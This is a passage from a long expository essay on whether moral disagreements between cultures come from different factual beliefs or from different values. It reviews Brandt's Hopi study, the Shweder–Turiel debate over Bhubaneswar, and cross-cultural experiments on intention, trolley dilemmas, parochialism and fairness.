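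This explanation doesn't cover every American who objects. Some would say that a child should not treat a bird this way even in innocent play, and that adults who know the bird suffers should stop him. They could know everything about the child's motives and still disagree with the informant. Brandt's conclusion still holds for them if the informant really thinks the play is acceptable.

Moody-Adams's doubt is more general and harder to answer, but it doesn't favor the other side. If outsiders can never know whether two peoples see an act in the same way, they also can't know that a factual misunderstanding explains the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that objections to fieldwork methods cast doubt on whether anyone has established deep moral disagreement, but don't necessarily give a reason to think there is none. In practice, the doubt is also a matter of degree,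 since a researcher who has asked about pain, the afterlife and the nature of animals knows more about what the Hopi were judging than one who has only watched the game.

Many anthropologists would accept the advice in these criticisms, if not the conclusions. Tilley (2000) observes in *Cultural Relativism* that anthropologists who now call themselves cultural relativists are seldom referring to an ethical theory. Often they mean that a researcher must study each custom in the context of its culture, which is what Brandt was trying to do.

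### Custom, principle and dissent

"Nobody objects to this" describes what people do, not what they think is right. Hopi adults could have disapproved of the rough play but thought it too trivial to mention, or thought that correcting a child was his own family's business. Plenty of parents elsewhere ignore behavior that they would condemn if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions self-deception and weakness of will as further reasons even a careful observer may misread a society's values.

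Brandt drew on the children's behavior and also questioned adults about their beliefs and attitudes. One man's remark about the game is decent evidence that he saw little wrong with it. Informants sometimes tell researchers what they think researchers want to hear, but a man who wanted to please a visitor from a society that disapproved of hurting animals would have had more reason to hide the game than to describe it. His remark is weaker evidence about the other Hopi he claimed to speak for.

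To show that people can disagree morally while sharing the relevant factual beliefs, Brandt needed only one Hopi man and one American who really shared them. But he also claimed that "groups" sometimes judge differently when their beliefs are identical, and for that he needed typical informants. Neither claim is about how common such disagreements are. Brandt chose the example of the birds because it seemed hard to explain by factual beliefs, so it can't be used to estimate what share of moral disagreements has a factual source.

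Brandt thought that societies tend to agree on matters that affect their survival, since every society must raise its young, divide its labor and protect its members from constant fear. He thought basic values were more likely to differ on other matters. The treatment of birds fits this pattern, because a society can survive whether or not its members care how a captured bird dies.

Moody-Adams also objected to treating a culture as a unit with a single set of values. Some Hopi may have hated the game. White Americans didn't all agree about animals, and many let boys shoot birds for fun. By comparing a typical Hopi attitude with a typical white American one, Brandt may have made each group look more uniform than it was.

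If so, his conclusion about the two peoples is weaker, but there may be more moral disagreement among people who agree on the facts than he reported. Two Hopi neighbors who had known the same birds and the same children all their lives would share far more background than Brandt shared with either of them. If one objected to the game and the other didn't, a hidden difference in their beliefs could still explain it, but a mistranslated word or an outsider's misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation.

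## When does an unfamiliar moral rule come from a different belief about the world?

In Bhubaneswar, a temple town in the Indian state of Orissa, people told researchers that a widow should not eat fish, but Americans saw nothing wrong with a widow doing so. In 1987 two groups of scholars published opposing explanations in the same book, *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children*. Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller argued that the Indians had a different moral outlook. Elliot Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indians might only have different beliefs about what happens when a widow eats fish.

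### The same cases in two places

In *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller compared the judgments of children aged 5 to 13 and of adults. The Indians were either Brahmans, orthodox Hindus with duties in the temple, or members of "untouchable" castes. The Americans came from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, a university neighborhood in Chicago. Everyone heard short descriptions of acts and judged them. The list mixed plain cases of harm and injustice with breaches of local rules about food, dress and the roles of the sexes. Turiel (2002), in *The Culture of Morality*, reports some of the results:

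| Act | Bhubaneswar | Hyde Park |
|---|---|---|
| A father breaks a promise to his son | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hospital workers refuse to treat an accident victim | Wrong | Wrong |
| A widow eats fish | Wrong | Not wrong |
| A son eats chicken just after his father's death | Wrong | Not wrong |
| A husband beats his wife for going to a movie without permission | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| A son takes most of the inheritance and leaves his sister little | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

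The Indians also thought it wrong for a husband to cook dinner for his wife or massage her legs. Shweder and his colleagues explained that a husband was like a god to his wife, and a god cannot be his devotee's servant. They compared the beating to the corporal punishment of a soldier who leaves his base without permission.

These results challenged Turiel's theory of moral development, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. Turiel had found that even four-year-olds say hitting would be wrong in any school, whether or not the teacher allowed it, but wearing pajamas to school would be fine if there were no rule against it. He concluded that people everywhere distinguish morality, which concerns harm, justice and rights, from convention.

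According to the summary in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* (Haidt, 1992), all the Indian groups treated the local rules as moral obligations that hold everywhere and that nobody can change. These included a rule about what widows eat, which looks like a convention. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention. People there saw the social order as part of nature, and a person's place in it determined her duties. Americans, by contrast, had a morality of rights, in which free individuals bind themselves by promises and contracts.

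### What fish does to a dead husband

Turiel, Killen and Helwig objected that the two groups had not judged the same act. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her husband's spirit. The Americans did not believe this. Both groups would presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's spouse, and if so, the rule against fish is a rule against harm. Karl Duncker had made the same kind of argument about lending at interest.

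Turiel calls these beliefs informational assumptions. They are beliefs about reality that people use in moral judgments, and they can come from observation, scientific theory or religion. He explains the chicken case the same way, since people in Bhubaneswar believed that a son who ate chicken the day after his father's death would prevent the father's soul from receiving salvation. On this account, some cases that had looked like convention are cases of harm, like the promise and the hospital. Turiel says only that this applies to "several" of the practices, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement it removes.

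Turiel treats the remaining two cases, the beating and the inheritance, as examples of social hierarchy rather than of beliefs about spirits, and he doubts that the people at the bottom accept their position as readily as Shweder supposed. The story of the beating mentioned the wife's injuries, and the two groups still disagreed about whether her husband had done wrong. The comparison with the army might still contain a factual premise, such as that a family without discipline will fall apart. A husband who hits his wife only for that reason could change his mind if he saw that other families manage without beatings, but one who thinks that disobedience deserves a beating would not.

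Turiel, Killen and Helwig also criticized the interviews. The Americans in Shweder's study rarely treated anything as a convention, although Americans in Turiel's studies often did, so the questions may have discouraged such answers in both countries. One question was whether the person should be stopped or punished. Turiel's group rejected this as a test of moral judgment because people also punish breaches of convention, as when a school disciplines a boy for not wearing his uniform. So Shweder's study gives better evidence that people in Bhubaneswar condemned the widow's meal than that they lacked a concept of convention.

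### Changing the assumption

Turiel reports that Cecilia Wainryb tested the role of informational assumptions with children, adolescents and young adults in 1991. She told them about a father who spanks his son out of tiredness and frustration, and about another who spanks his son for misbehaving. The pain was the same in both stories. All the participants condemned the tired father, but they disagreed about the one punishing misbehavior. Those who approved thought children learn from such pain, while most of those who disapproved thought spanking doesn't teach them anything.

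When Wainryb then asked the participants to imagine proof that they were wrong about whether spanking works, most said they would change their judgment. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement came from different factual beliefs, especially since both sides had condemned the tired father and so shared an objection to hurting a child for no purpose. But the participants were predicting their own reactions, and real evidence might have moved them less. Spanking is also a favorable case for Turiel, because its defenders mostly value it for its effects. Someone who thinks a naughty child deserves to suffer could still defend spanking if it taught the child nothing.

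In later studies, Wainryb and her colleagues asked people to judge parents in another culture who hit their children. In one version, people in that culture thought parents could hit their children whenever they wished. In another, they thought that evil spirits possessed disobedient children and that only a beating could drive the spirits out. Participants found the beating more acceptable when it came from the belief in spirits, even if they thought the belief was false. Children as young as five showed the same pattern. Like Lewis with the witch-hunters, the participants made allowances for a mistaken belief. But they may have only blamed the parents less, while still thinking it was wrong to beat the child.

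### Abortion and incest

For *Judging Social Issues* (1991), Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb interviewed American high school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest, and asked about killing and rape for comparison. Almost everyone said that killing and rape were wrong and would be wrong even if they were legal. Opinions about abortion varied and correlated strongly with beliefs about when life begins. Turiel concludes that both sides share the principle that taking a life is wrong, but disagree about whether abortion takes one.

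That makes the dispute factual only if the start of life is a factual question. Turiel treats it as one, though he says biologists have not agreed on the answer. But "life," like "person" in Smyth's account, may already contain a moral judgment. Turiel quotes Harry Blackmun, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who wrote that viability "reflects the biological facts and truths of fetal development." Biology can establish when a fetus could survive outside the womb. But in the same sentence, Blackmun said that before viability nobody can reasonably regard the fetus as having rights or interests distinct from the pregnant woman's, and biology cannot establish when a fetus acquires rights.

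The students' answers also varied with the reason for the abortion. Many who accepted abortion as a woman's choice thought it wrong to use it to choose a baby's sex. Many who condemned it as taking a life made an exception for pregnancies caused by rape, although they would not have accepted killing the child after birth. Turiel takes these answers as signs of uncertainty about whether the fetus is a life. The answers could equally come from values unrelated to the fetus's status, such as a dislike of sex discrimination or a belief that a woman owes less to a fetus she did not choose to conceive.

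Incest is the harder case for Turiel. Many students said that it was wrong, that it would be wrong in other countries, and that no law or custom could make it right, as people usually say of killing. But their explanations typically didn't mention harm, justice or rights. They appealed to custom, or to what was psychologically, biologically or religiously normal. Turiel and his colleagues decided not to call these judgments moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is just a choice of terminology, which doesn't explain why the students talked about incest as they did. If Americans can condemn an act everywhere without thinking that it hurts anyone, Hindus can too, and a belief that the widow's meal causes harm might accompany the rule without being the reason for it.

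### Acts without victims

Haidt tested whether people would moralize an act they did not think harmful. He and his colleagues interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. Half were children aged 10 to 12, half were adults aged 19 to 26, and each city had a richer and a poorer group. In one story used in the interviews, a woman cuts up her old flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, people eat their dead pet dog.

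Students at elite universities tended to call such acts matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, said the acts were wrong everywhere. People's emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their opinions about harm did. Social class also mattered much more than city, so a comparison of Brahmans with families in a university neighborhood may partly be a comparison of social classes.

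Haidt had kept Shweder's question about punishment and didn't ask whether an authority could make the acts acceptable. Berniūnas and colleagues followed Turiel's questions more closely in 2016 and 2020, and still found that participants moralized many acts they themselves called harmless. But people sometimes see victims that a researcher has overlooked. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) repeated an experiment about a man who spits in his own water glass at a dinner party, 71 percent of their participants thought his behavior negatively affected the other guests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether Turiel's definition of morality holds across cultures.

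### Can anyone check what a spirit feels?

The claim that a widow offends her husband's spirit by eating fish is about a non-moral fact, but that does not make it checkable. Turiel says it is hard for "earthly beings" to verify harm to souls and spirits. A fact-checker could test part of the belief by feeding some widows fish and measuring their sexual appetite, or by comparing the later love affairs of widows who eat fish and those who don't, but no trial could measure whether the husband's spirit is offended. In *The Culture of Morality*, Turiel also gives a shorter version of the belief, in which eating fish regularly offends the spirit and appetite plays no part. Someone who holds that version could accept any result of these tests and still condemn the meal.

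The belief about the spirit may not be enough to support the rule. Suppose a widow in Hyde Park became convinced that her late husband was watching her and minded when she ate fish. She might feel sorry for him, or she might decide that he no longer had a say in what she ate. To conclude that eating fish is wrong, she would also have to think that a widow owes her husband this kind of deference, which is easier to believe if a husband is like a god. Turiel's explanation fits the chicken case better, because most people would tell a son not to eat chicken if doing so really could cost his father salvation.

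The belief may also have come after the rule. People in Bhubaneswar may learn as children that widows don't eat fish, and hear about the spirit only when they ask why. A family that wants a widow to stay faithful to her dead husband has a motive to believe that fish is dangerous, and psychologists have found that people sometimes adopt factual beliefs to fit their moral views. Still, a belief that people invented to defend a rule can later become the main reason they keep it. The disagreement is derivative if people would drop the rule were their belief to change now. Following Wainryb's method, a researcher could ask people in Bhubaneswar whether a widow could eat fish if her husband's spirit didn't mind.

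### Shweder's later answer

In 1990 Shweder proposed that all cultures use three moral codes to different degrees. He and his colleagues developed the idea in 1997 under the names autonomy, community and divinity. The ethics of autonomy deals with harm, rights and justice, the ethics of community with duty and a person's place in a hierarchy, and the ethics of divinity with keeping the soul pure. Shweder and his colleagues thought autonomy took priority in the United States, while in India it served community and divinity.

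On this answer, people in Bhubaneswar do care about harm and fairness, but their other rules need not be about harm too. A widow could have a duty to avoid fish even if her husband's spirit never found out. This also makes beliefs and values harder to separate. "Food can pollute the soul" is a value judgment as well as a factual claim, because a polluted soul is one in a bad condition. An American who came to believe it would acquire a new idea of what is good for people along with a new belief about food.

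Turiel objected that describing a whole culture by its main ethic hides the people who reject it. The same practice may impose a duty on a wife and give her husband freedom, and women in such societies often resist arrangements they are supposed to accept. The Brahmans compared a family to an army when they defended the beating, but a wife could share all her husband's beliefs about souls and still think he had no right to hit her.

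## Do people in different societies judge the same described act differently?

Richard Brandt questioned a few Hopi at length. In a stipulated-facts study, researchers describe an act in a few sentences and ask many people, often in several societies, how bad it was. They can change one fact, such as whether a man hit someone on purpose, and see whether the verdicts change. They can also count how many people in each place disagree, which Brandt couldn't do with his interviews.

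The method does not let interviewers keep asking why, so researchers may not notice when listeners in two places make different assumptions about details a story leaves out.

### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, read such stories to 322 people in ten societies. Two were Western: Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. The others were the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji.

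In the stories, a man struck someone, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. Sometimes he did it on purpose and sometimes by accident, for example because he mistook the bag for his own. In other versions, the researchers left out his intention and gave him a motive for or against the act. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he should be punished and how it would affect his reputation.

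Across all the societies combined, a deliberate or motivated wrong had five times the odds of being rated one step more severe. The figure was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for forbidden food. Intention made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant difference overall in Yasawa or among the Himba.

People in every society still accepted some excuses. In a second set of stories, a man hit someone in self-defense, or to reach a bucket he needed to put out a fire. Both reasons led participants to judge him much less severely almost everywhere, including Yasawa. Societies differed more over a man who was insane, and over one who thought he was breaking up a fight when the two men were only playing. Participants in the two Western places judged these men much less severely, but the excuses made no difference in Yasawa. C. S. Lewis expected his readers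 to think better of the witch-hunters once they saw that the witch-hunters were mistaken about the facts, but many Yasawans might not.

In another story, the man believed it was praiseworthy to hit a weak person to toughen him up, but his community disagreed. No society treated this belief as an excuse. Cecilia Wainryb's participants, however, had made allowances for parents who beat their children to drive out evil spirits. People may forgive a false belief about the world more readily than an unpopular value, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

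The low figure for forbidden food is hard to interpret. Participants in Los Angeles, where the food was dog meat, rated eating it as roughly neutral whether or not the man knew what it was. People who see nothing wrong with eating dog have no reason to judge him less harshly for not knowing. Earlier experiments had suggested that intention matters less when people judge disgusting acts than when they judge harmful ones. But in *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report that the difference disappeared in later experiments that gave participants matching information about intention for both kinds of act. One of those experiments was in Iran, where purity is an important moral concern.

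### The well and the bag

Two people can agree that honest mistakes deserve no blame and still disagree about whether a particular mistake was honest. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, apply this to a version of the well case in which the man put insecticide in the water believing that it was safe. People who depend on scarce water may think that putting anything into a shared well is dangerous, so he should have known better. Someone with a tap at home may think that anyone could have made the same mistake. Part of this disagreement is factual, because it concerns how risky the act was, but how much care he owed the other villagers is a question of value.

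Dan Sperber's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture, raised a similar doubt about the bag. The people in the theft story don't know each other, but nearly all Yasawans do. Earlier fieldwork had found that Yasawans thought it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from people they knew in the village. Sperber also pointed out that Yasawans gave much the same mild rating to every act in the first set of stories. They might have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because they used the scale differently when the man had acted in self-defense or to put out a fire.

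Clark Barrett replied that different interpretations of the stories might explain some, much or all of the variation. He defended the study as a first measurement of how judgments vary, not an explanation of why. His team had asked participants to explain their judgments and planned to analyze the answers later.

Researchers can also measure what listeners believe about the man. Kupfer and colleagues describe work by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, who found that people infer more carelessness when an accident does more harm. This inference accounted for part of the extra punishment people wanted for the worse accident, but they still wanted more punishment after the researchers controlled for perceived carelessness. A similar analysis of the well story could show how much of the gap between Yasawa and Los Angeles remains among people who think the man was equally careless.

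### Can anyone know what another person intended?

Ethnographers report that people in many Pacific societies avoid talking about what others are thinking and say that nobody can really know, a norm called "opacity of mind." McNamara, Willard and colleagues, in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, studied its effect on moral judgment by comparing 151 Yasawans, who have this norm, with 219 Fijians of Indian descent and 561 North Americans, who don't. The Indo-Fijians were a useful comparison because they live under the same government as the Yasawans and depend heavily on their families, as the Yasawans do.

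Some of the stories described accidents, in which a person does harm without meaning to, and others described failed attempts to do harm. On a five-point scale, Yasawans rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts. The other two groups rated failed attempts worse, Indo-Fijians by 0.85 points and North Americans by 0.50. Yasawans still took intention into account, since they rated deliberate harm 0.29 points worse than accidental harm.

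In Medical Xpress' *An accident?* (2019), Aiyana Willard, one of the researchers, explained that people with opacity beliefs judge actions by their outcomes because they can never be certain of the intent. This explanation has a factual premise, that nobody can know what another person intended, and a value premise, that people shouldn't base a verdict on something they can't know. A North American might accept the value premise and reject only the factual one. The disagreement about accidents would then stem from a disagreement about whether intentions can be known.

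The researchers tried to prevent this by stating in each story what the person knew or wanted. They also asked participants whether he had acted on purpose or by accident. In the stories about accidents, Yasawans heard the same facts as the other two groups but didn't fully accept them. Their answers averaged close to the middle of the scale, more than a point less accidental than either other group's.

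McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may doubt that people really have accidents. Many villagers believe that sorcery can cause illness and death, so they may see a hidden intention behind even an event that nobody seems to control. Yasawans may also have distrusted the stated intention. Barrett and Saxe cite Alan Rumsey's research among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, who use the idea of opaque minds to warn one another not to trust what people say about their own motives. A listener with this attitude who hears that a man took the wrong bag by mistake may doubt it, since a thief would say the same thing.

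The Indo-Fijians departed from the stories in another way, rating the accidents' effect on the victim as slightly positive although the researchers had written these stories to end badly. So the two Fijian groups may have differed partly because one suspected that the man meant it and the other thought he had done little harm.

But the Yasawan norm combines a belief about what people can know with the view that a person's thoughts are his own private business. And where everyone depends on relatives for food and housing, people may think that good intentions don't excuse failing in a duty to family. Someone with these values could still condemn people for accidents even if he knew what they had intended.

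In a second study, the researchers had 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students think about either thoughts or actions before judging the stories. Those in the thoughts condition listed thoughts that God would or wouldn't want them to have. Yasawans in this condition then judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, the reverse of their usual ranking. If a few minutes of listing thoughts can reverse the ranking, it probably doesn't come from a firm conviction that outcomes matter more. But the task also asked whether God rewards or punishes people for their thoughts, and all the Yasawans were Christians, so it may also have reminded them that their religion condemns bad thoughts.

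A belief about consequences can also make people seem indifferent to intention. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes communities in Madagascar where people believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. In their view, innocent people suffer and the whole community has to repair the damage. Their response to incest is partly an attempt to stop a disaster, which they have reason to do whether or not anyone is to blame. But according to Barrett and Saxe, the same people think that someone who accidentally breaks a neighbor's bucket should apologize and replace it, while someone who breaks it on purpose should face a village assembly and pay extra. A researcher who asked them only about incest might wrongly conclude that intention doesn't matter to them.

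### Killing one person to save five

In the best-known trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge. Researchers use such cases to find out which features of a killing matter to people. Western participants often think it worse to cause a death than to let the same death happen.

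Abarbanell and Hauser (2010), in *Mayan morality*, presented dilemmas of this kind to Maya farmers in Mexico in their own language, Tseltal. The farmers judged letting someone die to be as bad as killing him. According to The Psychologist, the researchers thought the close social ties and obligations of rural Maya life probably explained this. In an earlier study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions among strangers, but not among friends. If the Maya imagined neighbors where Americans imagined strangers, both groups may have applied the same principle to different relationships.

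Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, tested this in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. Some of their stories replaced the trolley with a cattle stampede. In a first study, 78 percent of the participants who heard the bridge version said they would push the man, compared with about half in an online survey covering 42 countries. In a second study, at least 60 percent rated the sacrifice "good" or "very good" in every story, and the ratings didn't clearly depend on whether the bystander caused the death or merely failed to prevent it. The Maya hadn't distinguished between the two either, but they had rated both as bad. Close social ties can't explain why the two communities judged the sacrifice differently.

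The Nicaraguan villagers often explained their ratings without being asked, which gave the researchers some of the information an interview would. One said that burying five people would be a lot of work for the community. Others mentioned how few Mayangna there were, or the children five dead men would leave behind. None of these details were in the stories. But about 73 percent of the comments made some version of the argument that it is better for fewer people to die. The added details may have strengthened this view, but they probably don't explain most of it.

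The villagers' answers weren't very stable. In the first study, 47 people took part in two rounds, usually at least a week apart. The share who refused to sacrifice the one person rose from 8.5 percent in the first round to 27.7 percent in the second. A single answer to a strange story is weak evidence of a person's settled values.

Researchers found the opposite pattern among the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, who rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five. The researchers attributed this largely to fear that the dead man's relatives would take revenge. If so, the Yali may have refused because of the consequences, not because they thought it wrong to kill one person to save others. The Yali and the Nicaraguan villagers could both have wanted as few deaths as possible. An American who refuses on principle gives the same answer as the Yali for a different reason, much as the two drug officials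 had different reasons for rejecting the same drug.

Revenge killings also happen in the Nicaraguan village, though apparently less often. One elderly participant said the victim's family would try to kill the bystander, but still gave him credit for saving the five. If Yali participants expected only the same single act of revenge, their refusal would be a moral disagreement despite shared factual beliefs. If they expected a long feud, the disagreement could still come from different factual expectations.

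### Wrongs long ago and far away

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) reports how 237 adults judged seven acts, including a rape, a theft from a stranger and a husband beating his wife without provocation. The participants came from California and six of the societies in the larger study: the Tsimane', the Shuar, the Karo Batak, the Sursurunga, Yasawa and Storozhnitsa.

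On average, 95 percent of participants called an act "bad" or "extremely bad." People in Bhubaneswar had accepted a husband beating a wife who disobeyed him, but Fessler's team gave the husband they described no such reason. This near-agreement is good evidence that people in very different societies condemn unprovoked cruelty. It is weak evidence of how often they agree in general, because the researchers deliberately chose acts that involved clear harm or injustice.

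The researchers then asked participants to judge each act again, supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad," that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, participants on average judged the acts less severely when they were distant in time or place. An authority's approval clearly affected judgments in four. The researchers took this as evidence that moral judgment evolved mainly to deal with local affairs. They also saw it as a challenge to Elliot Turiel's view that people regard rules against harm and injustice as binding everywhere.

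Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, looked at the same data and counted how often people who had first called an act wrong still did so:

| Society | Long ago | Far away | An authority approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sursurunga | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| Shuar | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Karo Batak | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| California | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Storozhnitsa | 89% | 88% | 98% |
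| Yasawa | 86% | 83% | 87% |
| Tsimane' | 77% | 84% | 88% |

In every society, most judgments didn't soften, even if a move from "extremely bad" to "bad" counts as a change. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had predicted only that condemnation of distant wrongs would tend to weaken, not that people would find those wrongs acceptable. Participants whose ratings changed were several times more likely to soften them than to harden them.

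Both sides describe the data correctly. Most people think a rape or theft is wrong wherever it happens, and a minority judge distant cases somewhat less severely. The table tests Turiel's view better, because someone can think a distant crime is less terrible without thinking it permissible.

Some of the softening may come from beliefs that listeners added. Piazza and Sousa suggest that participants may have thought an authority who approved of the beating knew something they didn't, such as why the man hit his wife. Participants who were told that an act happened long ago might likewise have imagined hunger, or a place without courts. Participants may also have reported what people in the distant society would think instead of their own view. Fessler and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because distance softened judgments of some acts much more than others. But participants who believed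 that people long ago tolerated wife-beating and hated theft would produce that kind of pattern if they were reporting those people's views.

### The magistrate and the mob

In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Fitzpatrick (2014) describes an unpublished study in which Kaiping Peng and others checked whether two groups agreed on some of the facts. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. In the story, many people will die in a riot unless the authorities punish someone at once. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man.

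The Americans tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The researchers also asked factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering. They found no significant differences between the groups' answers to these questions.

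This is better evidence of different values than the trolley cases, because the researchers measured some of the beliefs that might have explained the difference. Fitzpatrick points out that the two groups still had much in common. By blaming the townspeople, the Chinese students seemed to accept that the innocent man had been wronged. Both groups may have cared about his liberty and about peace in the town, but disagreed over how much of one to give up for the other. That is a difference in the value premise, as in John and his mother's disagreement about football.

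But almost anyone would agree on the factual points Fitzpatrick mentions, that prison is unpleasant and that riots hurt people. The students could still have disagreed about whether the town would find out that the man was innocent, or whether the real murderer would kill again. They may also have had different ideas about courts. Someone who thinks most courts are honest may fear that a frame-up will destroy the public's trust in them, while someone who assumes courts often convict innocent people may think there is little trust to lose. Researchers could test this by adding to the story that nobody ever learns the truth and the murderer never kills again, then asking students first whether they believe these additions and then whether the authorities did the right thing.

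## How much disagreement about fairness remains when everyone has the same facts?

Listeners often add their own details to a story about a riot or a poisoned well. Economists have designed a stipulated-facts study that leaves less to imagine. Two real people do a job, and one of them gets all the pay. An outsider, called a spectator, knows why and decides whether to give some of the money to the other worker. Spectators gain nothing either way, so they can't disagree out of self-interest, as the two sides in Stevenson's wage dispute could.

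### Six dollars and nothing

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, ran this experiment with 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. They hired 1,334 workers through an online job market to do short tasks, paired them, and provisionally gave one worker in each pair $6 and the other nothing. Each spectator then decided the final payments for one pair.

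The researchers randomly assigned the spectators to one of three groups:

- Luck: a lottery had decided which worker got the $6, and the spectator could move any whole number of dollars to the other worker.
- Merit: the more productive worker had got the $6, and the spectator had the same options.
- Cost: a lottery had decided, but every dollar the spectator gave to one worker took two dollars from the other, so an equal split left them with $2 each.

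The researchers also tried to prevent other differences in belief. They told spectators that the workers hadn't known the pay in advance, so nobody could think the prize had made one worker try harder. Spectators also knew that the workers would never find out who had first received the money, and weren't told the workers' nationality. In a follow-up experiment, some spectators heard that the workers knew the result of the lottery, but this made almost no difference to the spectators' choices.

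To measure how much inequality a spectator accepted, the researchers divided the difference between the two final incomes by their total. An equal split scores 0, a split of $5 and $1 scores 0.67, and leaving one worker with everything scores 1. With two people, this measure is equivalent to the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality.

### Americans and Norwegians

Across all three groups, the Americans accepted inequality of 0.43 on average and the Norwegians 0.24. Replacing luck with merit raised the figure by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. If the three groups were equally large, the averages were about 0.36 for luck and 0.56 for merit among Americans, and about 0.17 and 0.33 among Norwegians. So Americans accepted about as much inequality from a lottery as Norwegians did from a difference in performance.

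Cost mattered much less. It raised accepted inequality by 0.011 in the United States and 0.049 in Norway, and neither increase was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Most spectators in both countries still split the money equally, even though this destroyed a third of it:

| Share who split the money equally | Luck | Merit | Luck, with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.5% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
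| Norway | 78.4% | 35.6% | 76.0% |

These shares give the chance that two people picked at random from the same country would disagree about whether to split the money equally. For Americans, it falls from 50 percent under luck, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, to 26 percent under merit. For Norwegians, it rises from 34 percent under luck to 46 percent under merit. Everyone in each group had the same facts, so the amount of disagreement that remained depended on what those facts were.

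Almås and colleagues explained the choices by three views of fairness. Egalitarians think the workers should get the same amount whatever caused the difference. Meritocrats accept a difference that comes from performance but not one that comes from luck. Libertarians, in the narrow sense used here, think the money should stay where it is in both cases. Each spectator faced only one situation, so the researchers couldn't tell which view any individual held, but they estimated how common each view was by comparing the groups. Meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, at 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians. Libertarians made up 29.4 percent of Americans and 13.8 percent of Norwegians, while egalitarians made up 15.3 percent of Americans and 35.6 percent of Norwegians.

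Conservatives accepted more inequality than other people in both countries. But Norwegian conservatives, at 0.32, accepted less than Americans who weren't conservative, at 0.40.

### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which together have 80 percent of the world's population, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* The study appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in September 2026. The polling company Gallup recruited the spectators in 2018. They could leave the $6 and $0 as they were, move a quarter of the money, or split it equally. In the cost group, half of any money they moved was lost.

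The reason for the inequality again mattered much more than the cost of reducing it. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, people accepted an average inequality of 0.366 when luck caused it, 0.678 when merit caused it, and 0.417 when luck caused it and redistribution had a cost. An early draft with the same title, by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), estimated a somewhat smaller difference between merit and luck, 0.26 instead of 0.31, and about the same effect of cost.

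Countries differed most over inequality caused by luck. In the draft results, Norwegians accepted the least inequality from a lottery and the Chinese accepted the most. Learning that the better-paid worker had performed better made the least difference in India and China, and the most in Canada and Australia. AlphaGalileo reports that a majority in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance.

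The meritocratic view is most common in the West. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.62 between the share of meritocrats in a country and its income per person, but they couldn't say why. People in countries that reward performance may come to think such rewards are fair, or people who already think so may build institutions that reward performance.

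Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 50 percent of people worldwide are meritocrats, 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians, but these shares don't fit the averages in the same article. Almås and colleagues estimate the share of libertarians as the share of people who accept inequality from luck. The average for such inequality is 0.366 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so at least 37 percent of people must have accepted some and would count as libertarians. If another 30 percent are egalitarians, no more than about a third can be meritocrats. The newspaper may have used another definition or weighted the countries differently. It is safer to conclude only that all three views have many supporters.

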